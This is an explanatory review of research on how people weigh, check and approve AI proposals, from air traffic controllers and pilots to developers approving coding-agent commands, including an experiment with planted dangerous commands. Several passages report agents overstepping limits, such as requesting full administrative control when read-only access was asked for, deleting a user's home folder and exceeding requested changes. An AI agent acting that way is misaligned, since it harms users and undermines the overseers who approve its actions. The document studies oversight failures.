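Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people misuse what they know through "naïve advice weighting". When people adjust an algorithm's prediction, they tend to average it with their own, giving the algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they have relevant information the algorithm lacks.

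Suppose a baker gets a daily sales forecast from an algorithm. On an ordinary day, the baker has no information that the algorithm lacks, but has a hunch that sales will be higher than forecast. On the day of a street fair, the baker knows about the fair and the algorithm has no data on it. The baker always averages the algorithm's forecast with their own.

| Loaves | Ordinary day | Day of the fair |
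|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Baker's own forecast | 130 | 160 |
| Average, which the baker uses | 115 | 130 |
| Actual demand | 100 | 160 |

The baker makes 15 loaves too many on the ordinary day, by giving weight to a hunch that should have been ignored, and 30 too few on the day of the fair, when the forecast to ignore was the algorithm's. The same habit of giving weight to both causes under-reliance on the algorithm on the ordinary day and over-reliance on it on the day of the fair.

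Now suppose there are nine ordinary days and one day with a fair. Averaging produces a total error of 9 × 15 + 30 = 165 loaves. Following the algorithm every day produces an error of 60, all on the day of the fair. If the baker gives the algorithm a fixed weight *w* between 0 and 1, the total error is 270 − 210*w*, which is lowest, at 60, when *w* is 1. But a baker who followed the algorithm on ordinary days and their own forecast on the day of the fair would make no error. People can therefore know something valuable and still do worse than the algorithm, because they also adjust its forecasts when they know nothing useful.

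This could explain part of the judges' results, though Angelova and colleagues did not test it. The radiology model can't be used to test it either, because it estimates one pair of weights for all cases, with and without the history. An approver who can only allow or refuse a proposal can't average two answers, but can make a similar mistake by refusing about the same share of proposals whether or not they know a relevant fact.

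*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it didn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The baker in the example would answer "zero" on ordinary days and "60 more" on the day of the fair. The paper proves, using simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. But people need to know what the algorithm has already used, which the Allegheny workers often didn't.

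Some professionals do seem to vary how much they rely on an AI. *Managing Intelligence*, a study of insurance brokers, found that they followed an AI's recommendations on matters such as a patient's total expected costs but overruled it on the details of doctor networks, where they knew more. The AI improved outcomes by an average of $278, and customers who received AI-based recommendations were less likely to switch plans later. The brokers may have had an easier task than the radiologists because they could judge costs and doctor networks separately, while a radiologist has to combine the patient's history and the AI's prediction into a single judgment about the same finding.

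### When the approver is the one missing context

In all these examples, a person knows something that the AI does not. Someone who approves an agent's actions may instead lack information that the agent has. They know what the user wants, but the agent may have spent the past hour reading files, running tests and hitting errors that they never saw.

| Person deciding | What they may know that the AI doesn't | What the AI may have that they don't |
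|---|---|---|
| Driver | A closed gate, or a reason for the trip | Traffic data from roads out of sight |
| Call screener | The caller's story and likely motives | A formula for weighing hundreds of records |
| Radiologist | Symptoms and laboratory results | Patterns from about 224,000 X-rays |
| Approver of an agent's action | What the user meant by the request | Files, errors and results from earlier steps |

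Drivers also lack some of the app's information, but the app sums up its traffic data in an arrival time, which they can compare with the time for their usual route. An approval prompt has no such summary. If an agent makes an odd request to delete a folder, the approver can't tell from the line of code whether the agent has misunderstood the task or found out ten steps ago that the folder contains only duplicates.

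An odd-looking proposal is therefore a weaker warning to an approver than an odd route is to a driver. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. Half of the bad ones look odd to the approver, and so do 5% of the 980 good ones, because the reasons for them lie in earlier steps. That makes 59 odd-looking proposals, of which only ten are bad. An approver who refuses all 59 is wrong about five times out of six and still allows the other ten bad proposals. After a few dozen needless refusals, the approver may decide that there is usually a good reason for the odd proposals and start allowing them too.

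The call screeners had a milder version of this problem. The county deliberately told them little about how the tool worked, so they couldn't manipulate its inputs. They tried to work out how it scored cases by betting on scores and by running the tool with and without a particular relative. Their guesses were often right, but one screener said that the allegations made no difference, then saw a score rise after adding new ones. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Some workers came to distrust the tool, and one compared using it to "religious faith". Another said they would pay more attention to the score if they knew where it came from.

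But the screeners could open the family's records and judge the case for themselves, which probably helped them correct the faulty scores. An approver who sees only the latest command can't do the same unless the interface supplies the earlier steps or the approver goes looking for them. Some approvers ask for an explanation, like the developer who questions an agent before letting it delete anything. This helps when the agent has a good reason that the approver couldn't see, but less when the agent misread the request, because its explanation will probably contain the same mistake. For example, the agent that tried to cancel the wrong job on a shared cluster could have truthfully explained that it had chosen the job with the closest matching name.

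## Do people reject proposals that clash with their own experience or plan?

A proposal can clash with the solution a person would have chosen, with what they can see at the time, with the system's past mistakes, or with what they asked for. Samson and Sumi's drivers described the first three: they preferred their regular routes, saw traffic that didn't match the display, and avoided a road where the app had got them stuck before. They said less about clashes with their request, since drivers ask an app for little more than a destination. A programmer, though, might ask an agent to "tidy up the login page", which the agent can misread in many ways.

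Some of these clashes are better reasons to reject a proposal than others. If an agent builds something the user didn't ask for, the user has good reason to refuse it. But if the agent only solves the problem differently from how the user would have, its solution may be as good or better. Someone who judges proposals only by whether they match their own solution will reject good alternatives and accept a bad proposal whenever they would have made the same mistake.

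### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers have to resolve "conflicts", in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Software can suggest how to do this, but controllers' reluctance to accept it has held back several systems. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment that tested whether controllers object to advice because it differs from what they would do themselves.

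Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each two-minute scenario contained one planned conflict among other traffic. The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the waypoints so that controllers wouldn't recognise repeats. About three weeks later, the same controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its suggestions were the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half were a colleague's, which also worked but moved a different aircraft or used a different manoeuvre. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and could use another solution if they rejected it.

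Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions (192 of 256) and 56.6% of their colleagues' (145 of 256). They also responded to their own about a second faster. Traffic affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in the more crowded scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully, much as the drivers who were late took the fastest route without further thought.

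Some of the preference for matching advice may be a preference for better solutions. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the conflicts made some solutions arguably better than others, and later found that most controllers favoured the same general solution to conflicts of this kind. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers turn one aircraft to the right, and the other four slow down its neighbour. When the researchers swap the solutions, the 12 receive the slowdown and the four receive the turn. If every controller accepts the turn 80% of the time and the slowdown 40% of the time, whichever they chose earlier, they will accept 70% of their own solutions and 50% of their colleagues'. That gap is about as large as the real one, even though no controller in the example prefers a solution because it is their own.

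Controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions, 64 of 256 according to Westin and 61 according to TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*. They said afterwards that they hadn't recognised any of them. One possible reason is that people don't solve the same problem in the same way every time. Westin found that controllers facing repeated conflicts were consistent in their general approach, such as passing one aircraft behind another, but not in details such as which way to turn and by how much.

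Another possibility is that controllers dislike advice from a machine. Westin tested this with five experienced controllers, presenting some advice as a human's and some as a computer's. They said they preferred the human adviser, but their decisions didn't reflect this. Five people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

Controllers rejected about 43 of every 100 solutions from colleagues. Based on the rejected replays, they would probably have rejected about 25 even if the advice had matched their own solutions. Counting rejections alone would therefore exaggerate how often people refuse advice because they would have done something different.

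The experiment also compared requiring controllers' consent with giving them 15 seconds to veto a proposal, and Westin found no difference in acceptance. Controllers seldom let the time run out, so the choice between the two rarely mattered.

In a smaller follow-up, *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016), nine trainee controllers again accepted matching advice more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine people, that could easily happen even if the effect is real. The researchers had recorded the trainees' solutions on one version of the display and replayed some of them on another, where trainees more often solved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed. Some of the "matching" advice may therefore no longer have matched what they would have done.

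### Pilots who saw the computer's route first

A controller can often think of a solution within seconds. Planning a flight around a storm takes longer, so a computer's suggestion may arrive before the person has a plan to compare it with. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how this affects professional pilots. They randomly assigned 30 airline pilots, ten to each group, to three versions of a planning program:

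- Sketching: the pilot drew a route from waypoint to waypoint, and the computer calculated the fuel, time and best altitudes.
- Suggestions on request: the pilot could also ask for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain.
- Automatic suggestions: the pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a route of its own at the start.

In one case, thunderstorms lay across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The software treated the weather forecast as certain. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could merge. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, it suggested a better route to the west. The automatic version displayed the eastern route.

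One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request suggestions and four of the ten who saw a suggestion automatically. With groups this small, a gap as large as one against four would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the version made no difference.

An earlier case provides stronger evidence that suggestions change what pilots choose, although the computer's route was reasonable in that case. Of the 20 pilots who had access to computer suggestions, 18 took the proposed route around the north of a storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six flew farther from the storm.

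Layton and colleagues attribute this difference to how the pilots worked. Sketchers had to choose each leg of the route. When deciding whether to turn towards the destination at one waypoint near the storm or continue past the bad weather, they zoomed in, saw how close the shorter route came to the storm, and began to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map, checked the time and fuel, and found nothing wrong with it.

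So making their own plan may help people more by making them look closely at the situation than by giving them an alternative. A pilot who sees a storm beside the next leg can notice that the proposal clashes with the weather, while one who sees only a line across the country has less reason to examine the relevant weather, even with the same data available.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for why pilots chose the poor route, and those pilots weren't necessarily careless. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of them produced a western route but ruled it out solely because they saw moderate turbulence near its end, then returned to the computer's route without examining its risks as closely. One of these pilots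 said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

Some pilots also chose poor routes when they worked without suggestions. In another case, four of the ten sketchers flew south around a storm and into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 19 took the faster northern route. In the San Antonio case, one sketcher's detour was so wide that it used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. The sketcher who chose the poor eastern route had no help from the computer.

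The sketchers never saw a computer-generated route, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who plan first will reject a poor suggestion they receive afterward. It does support a narrower point about timing. The researchers also tested 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) conclude from both groups, in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, that a suggestion made early in a person's thinking can change how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives.

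Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines receive suggestions from an AI program called Flyways while they are planning a route. Kwon reports in the magazine *Aerospace America* that they accepted 32% of its suggestions during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The head of the company that makes Flyways says people tend to stick with familiar routes. That may explain some of the rejections, but dispatchers can also have good reasons to reject a suggestion, and the program prompts them for their reasons whenever they do. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the rejected suggestions were worth taking. The airline calculated that Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022, even though dispatchers were free to refuse its suggestions.

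### After a system has made a mistake

People may also reject a sound proposal because the system got something wrong before. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this. Participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their reward. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person after the same mistake.

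This reaction can leave people worse off. If an algorithm makes 10 mistakes in 100 forecasts and a person makes 20, someone who switches to the person after the algorithm's first mistake should expect twice as many mistakes from then on. That first mistake is evidence about the algorithm's accuracy, but choosing well requires comparing that accuracy with the person's.

The finding is narrower than the name "algorithm aversion" suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that other researchers have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Antoniou (2025, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human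 answers. The two results are compatible, because people may not object to an algorithm until they see it fail.

People can also reject one of a system's proposals without abandoning the system. Participants in the forecasting experiments made a single choice about all future forecasts, so abandoning the algorithm meant giving up its good forecasts along with the bad. The driver who avoided one road after getting stuck there still trusted Waze elsewhere. Westin cites a study in which air traffic controllers kept using a conflict-warning system even though 45% of its alarms were false. The controllers compared the alarms with the underlying traffic data, and safety did not suffer. People who can check each output have less need to abandon a system because of its past errors.

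*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 software developers who use coding agents, found no sign that knowing about problems makes people more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

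The survey doesn't directly test algorithm aversion, which might lead us to expect the opposite, because a developer can know about an incident from the news without ever seeing their own agent fail. People who approve actions freely may run into more incidents, in which case the habit came before the knowledge. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show which came first.

### When an agent departs from the request

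Wu and colleagues also asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. Respondents could give several reasons.

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
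| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The first and third reasons are clashes with the request, and the third is a form of overreach. The second can be a clash with the developer's preferred solution, although an approach can also be wrong by any standard. Fewer developers mentioned dangerous actions, but this doesn't show that they overlook them. The table counts developers who gave each reason, and agents may misunderstand tasks more often than they attempt something destructive, so a developer could stop every dangerous command and still rarely need to.

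Wu and colleagues found that developers' preferences about when an agent should pause were related to the problems they had dealt with. Of those who had intervened over a misunderstanding, 66% wanted the agent to ask when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Of those who had stopped an agent from changing too much, 59% wanted it to check with them before departing from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. The researchers found no such link for developers who had intervened over risky commands.

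Developers who said they carefully reviewed their agents' code were about as likely as the others to approve the agents' actions without close review. About half of the developers (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

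The 61% includes developers who approved only one of seven types of action without close review, so it may be less worrying than it sounds. A developer who allows every web search but examines every deletion may be using their attention sensibly. Wu and colleagues therefore treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

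One likely reason for the difference between code and actions is that code changes are easier to check against the request. Developers usually review these changes as a "diff", a display of the lines that the agent added and removed, which they can compare with what they asked for and return to later. To judge a command before it runs, they have to predict what it will do, and its effects may never appear in the code.

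Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands and access to personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. General carefulness probably doesn't fully explain the link, because careful code review as a whole had no such association with approvals. The researchers tested 76 combinations of review practices and actions, and only six showed a reliable link. One of the six was in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation more likely to let an agent read sensitive files without close review.

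### Why users reject more plans than permission requests

A similar contrast appears in Claude Code, where Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. One explanation is that a plan describes the work in terms that users can compare with what they wanted. Someone who asked for a small repair will notice a plan to rebuild the whole page, but may see nothing wrong with a command that starts the rebuilding.

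The difference could also arise because plans contain more that can go wrong. Suppose a plan combines *n* decisions, and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance that the user rejects the plan is then

1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 decisions, this comes to about 39%. In this example, users examine each part of a plan no more closely than a permission request. Real decisions are not independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil a whole plan, but the calculation shows that the gap alone is weak evidence of closer attention. Plans may also often be flawed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often produced overcomplicated solutions.

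Plans are probably also rarer than permission requests. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times while carrying out a single plan, so users could still be reading plans after they have stopped reading requests. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is consistent with this: people caught fewer of the commands as the number of earlier prompts grew. But Anthropic doesn't report how many plans the average user sees, so we can't compare a user's tenth plan with their tenth request.

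Automatic approval rules also make the comparison harder. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that automatically allows some commands. These users never see some of the requests they would most readily approve, which should raise the rejection rate among the rest and makes 3% look even lower. But users who turn off the prompts entirely contribute no approvals or rejections.

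Finally, users may reject plans to improve them. They lose little by doing so, because the agent hasn't built anything yet and they can explain what to change. Suppose users start 100 tasks and eventually accept a plan for every one, but ask for 64 revisions in total. The agent presents 164 plans and users reject 64 of them, or 39%, without abandoning a single task. The rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show how many tasks users abandon.

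Rejecting plans in this way may even make people more willing to use the system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. Asking for a revised plan gives users similar control. Such requests also fit the idea that users compare plans with their intentions, because someone who asks for a change has usually noticed a difference between the plan and what they want.

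The controller experiment gives some independent support for that idea. Controllers saw matching and differing advice equally often and in the same form, and they couldn't send a suggestion back for revision. They still rejected differing advice more often, so neither rarity nor refinement can explain that result. Comparison with one's own intention probably accounts for part of the 39%, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much. To find out, an experimenter could put the same departure from a user's instructions into a plan and into a single request, show people both equally often, and count how many notice each.

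Users also need to know what they want before they can compare a plan with it. Some give an agent a vague task and work that out only as they read its plan. They are in a similar position to the pilots who saw the computer's route first, and may judge the steps on the screen without noticing a better approach or a missing precaution.

A plan can match the request even when the command that carries it out does not. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing information. It tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated reviewer blocked it. A plan to "set up billing access" would have looked right to the person who asked for it. To catch the mistake in the command, that person would have needed to know what the role allowed.

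## Why do approvers let harmful proposals through?

The danger in the billing command was hard to see, but people also approve commands that are obviously dangerous. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often they do this.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

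Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, whereas the automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

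If either the testers or the automated reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the reviewer alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise as harmful too.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

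The setting may have affected these results. Testers had no work of their own to lose, and anyone who assumed the test environment held nothing valuable had little reason to read each prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and built the automated reviewer. It used the results to justify making auto mode the default, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. An outside group that chose its own dangerous commands could provide a more independent test.

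The experiment also measured only one of the two rates needed to judge a reviewer. Testers accepted 86.4% of the bad proposals, but Anthropic doesn't report how many good ones they refused. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have stopped about as many dangerous commands. The testers were probably more selective than that, since Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of prompts. But that rate alone doesn't show how well the users choose, as with the two reviewers who each approved 97% of proposals.

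### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored the harm in each session on a scale from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (such as deleting rows from a live database) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

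Harm at least that severe, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

These were ordinary sessions from before auto mode became the default, so users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one. Someone about to work on a live database might have kept manual approval on because the work was dangerous. In that case, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

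The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and each had 63 seriously harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

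Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from actions that a broad standing rule allowed without anyone seeing them. Auto mode sets such rules aside, so part of its advantage could come from reviewing commands that manual users had exempted. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about inattentive approvers than the experiment with testers, although it covers real work.

### How much habituation explains

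The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect if testers became habituated to the prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners likewise said they had become less careful over time.

But habituation during the session can't explain most of the approvals. If all 1,053 testers had been as alert as those who saw the dangerous command early, about 179 would have stopped it instead of 143. Those 36 extra stops are only 4% of the 910 approvals. Among testers who had seen few prompts before the command, more than four in five still approved it.

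Testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts without much thought. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which people did this with consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. A professional tester has probably clicked through thousands of these dialogs, so even the first prompt of the session may have seemed routine. The experiment can't test this because it had no group of people who were new to such dialogs.

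Even the decline during the session may come from learning rather than habituation. Every harmless prompt is evidence that dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a tester starts out considering every possible share of dangerous prompts equally likely. After *n* harmless prompts, the tester should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 14% after five prompts and about 2% after fifty. A tester could therefore pay less attention without being tired or bored.

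The testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been different people from those who had seen five, and some may have worked faster and read less from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, or whether everyone worked long enough to see 50. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that these can't be told apart from clicks alone.

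Repetition doesn't always make people less accurate. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and found no decline in accuracy over the task. But both answers took equal effort in that task, whereas rejecting a proposal at an approval prompt holds up the work.

### Looking for something rare

Rarity can make people miss things even when they are looking for them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those images. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

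Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. The app mixed images that needed labels with images on which users received feedback. For every user, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. Among the feedback images, the share was 20% for some users and 50% for others. Users in the 20% group missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Users in the 50% group missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

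These users were labelling comparable images, so the cells were about equally hard to see. People who had come to expect few cancerous cells apparently wanted stronger evidence before they reported one. That is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, because most doubtful cases are harmless when danger is rare. But approving a harmful deletion is usually much worse than a needless refusal.

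Participants in the galaxy experiment showed the opposite pattern, doing worse on whichever type was more common. They correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up 10% of the pictures, 72% when they made up half and 62% when they made up 90%. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. When the mix was uneven, the longer the run before someone switched answers, the more likely the switch was to be wrong.

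The difference may lie in what people expected. The students knew the share of cancerous cells before each block of images, whereas nobody told the galaxy sorters the mix or whether their answers were correct. Approvers seem closer to the students, since they have learned from long experience that nearly every command is harmless. But none of these experiments used approval prompts. Anthropic gave every tester a single dangerous command, so its results can't show whether more testers would have caught it if dangerous commands had been common.

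Low base rates also explain mistakes on ambiguous cases better than mistakes on clear ones. A student who needs strong evidence will pass over a blurry cell that might be cancerous. But the testers' command was clearly dangerous, and anyone who read and understood it should have noticed, even if they needed strong evidence. Many of the 910 testers who approved it probably never read it properly.

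### What a check is worth

Skipping a prompt can be a reasonable decision if reading it costs more than it is likely to save. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the proposal is bad, *s* is the chance that a check finds the problem, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it and *c* is the cost of the check. The following numbers are invented, but they show how different the decision can be for a driver and an approver.

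| | Driver looking at a route | Approver reading a command |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proposal is bad (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a check finds the problem (*s*) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | 10 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Expected benefit of checking | 2.4 minutes | 0.19 minutes |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | A glance | 0.5 minutes |

A glance at the map saves the driver 2.4 minutes on average. A bad proposal would lose the approver 24 times as much time as a bad route loses the driver, but bad proposals are 300 times rarer, so half a minute of reading saves only about 12 seconds on average. Over 1,000 prompts, the approver would spend 500 minutes reading to save 192. Checking would save time overall only if a bad command wasted more than 0.5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 625 minutes, or over ten hours.

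Experiments confirm that people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had people choose among four possible exits from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave only its answer, participants accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which took less effort to check. In the larger mazes, they also accepted more wrong answers when the AI described its route in words than when it drew the route on the maze.

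One display turned the AI's route blue wherever it passed through a wall. People who saw it accepted none of the AI's wrong answers, though there were only 15 of them. In another experiment, 114 people received either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and accepted fewer wrong AI answers at the higher rate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly found that people with access to AI advice gave more correct answers when money was at stake.

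In the maze experiments, one of the AI's answers in five was wrong, a much higher error rate than most approvers face, and participants had seen it make mistakes during training. The experiments show that people check less when checking takes more effort, but not how often they would check if only one answer in a thousand were wrong.

Reading a command may not be enough for an approver to find the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the named file contains. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file called "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" also stands for that folder. If reading the line gives only a 10% chance of noticing such a problem, half a minute of reading is worthwhile only when the loss is above 5,000 minutes. Opening the file as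 well would raise the chance of noticing the problem (*s*), but also the time spent checking (*c*).

A longer record of the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small errors with large effects when they checked a detailed display of an agent's steps. Many developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues also found supervising agents mentally demanding, even though most said agents reduced their workload.

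People may also underestimate the loss, because the average depends on disasters that few of them have experienced. Suppose 99 of every 100 bad commands cause a loss of 240 minutes each, and the other causes a loss of 100,000, perhaps by destroying a database that has no backup. The average loss is then about 1,240 minutes, and the half-minute check is worthwhile. An approver who has seen only the ordinary failures would assume a loss of 240 minutes and skip the check.

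The calculation doesn't fully excuse the testers, however. Three seconds of reading may be enough to notice a clearly dangerous command, and a check that short is worthwhile whenever the loss would be more than about an hour of work. People with four hours of their own work at risk should therefore read the prompts. The testers had no such work at risk, so skipping the prompts could have made sense for them. If this is why they did so badly, people working on their own projects might do better.

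Some people with a lot to lose don't check either. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering both actual damage and security weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. A few reports involved both. The researchers say some users turn off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

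These reports show that approvers can fail long before a dangerous command appears, by deciding not to see any prompts. We can't tell from them how often that decision ends badly, because people rarely complain publicly about a session when nothing went wrong.

### When someone else bears the loss

Approvers often risk other people's time as well as their own. Suppose a bad command wastes 2,000 minutes of a team's time, but the approver loses only a tenth of that. With *p* and *s* as before, half a minute of checking saves the team 1.6 minutes on average but saves the approver only 0.16. An approver who counted only personal losses would therefore skip a check that the team would want. Checking would be worthwhile for that approver only if the total loss were above 6,250 minutes, which is more than two and a half working weeks.

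*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse the conflict between a worker's interests and an institution's. The worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result, while the institution bears its own losses from mistakes. In one example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. A worker who is neither lazy nor biased can therefore make the best choice for themselves and still leave the institution worse off than it was without AI.

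Small differences in approvers' ability to find problems can also lead to very different behaviour. In the simpler formula, suppose an approver would personally lose 800 minutes from a bad command. Someone with a 65% chance of finding the problem expects to save 0.52 minutes by checking, so they will spend the half-minute a check takes. Someone with a 60% chance expects to save only 0.48 minutes, so they will never check and will catch nothing, despite being almost as capable.

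Improving the AI can even let more harm through. Suppose an approver who has an 80% chance of finding problems faces the same 800-minute loss. If one command in 1,000 is bad, checking each command saves 0.64 minutes on average, which is more than the check takes. The approver therefore checks, and one bad command in every 5,000 commands gets through. If a better agent proposes half as many bad commands, checking saves only 0.32 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so the approver stops checking and one bad command in every 2,000 gets through. The approver is better off because the time saved outweighs the extra risk, but anyone who shares the loss without sharing the saved time is worse off.

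Real approvers also care about their colleagues and may fear blame, which gives them more reason to avoid mistakes. But they get little blame for a mistake that surfaces months later or that nobody can trace to a particular approval. Huang and colleagues' model shows that a conflict of interest could be enough to cause poor oversight, but not how many real failures it causes.

### Doctors who reject most warnings

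Drug-safety alerts in hospitals show that repetition can lead people to reject recommendations as easily as accept them. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software displays a warning, which the doctor can usually override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of such alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

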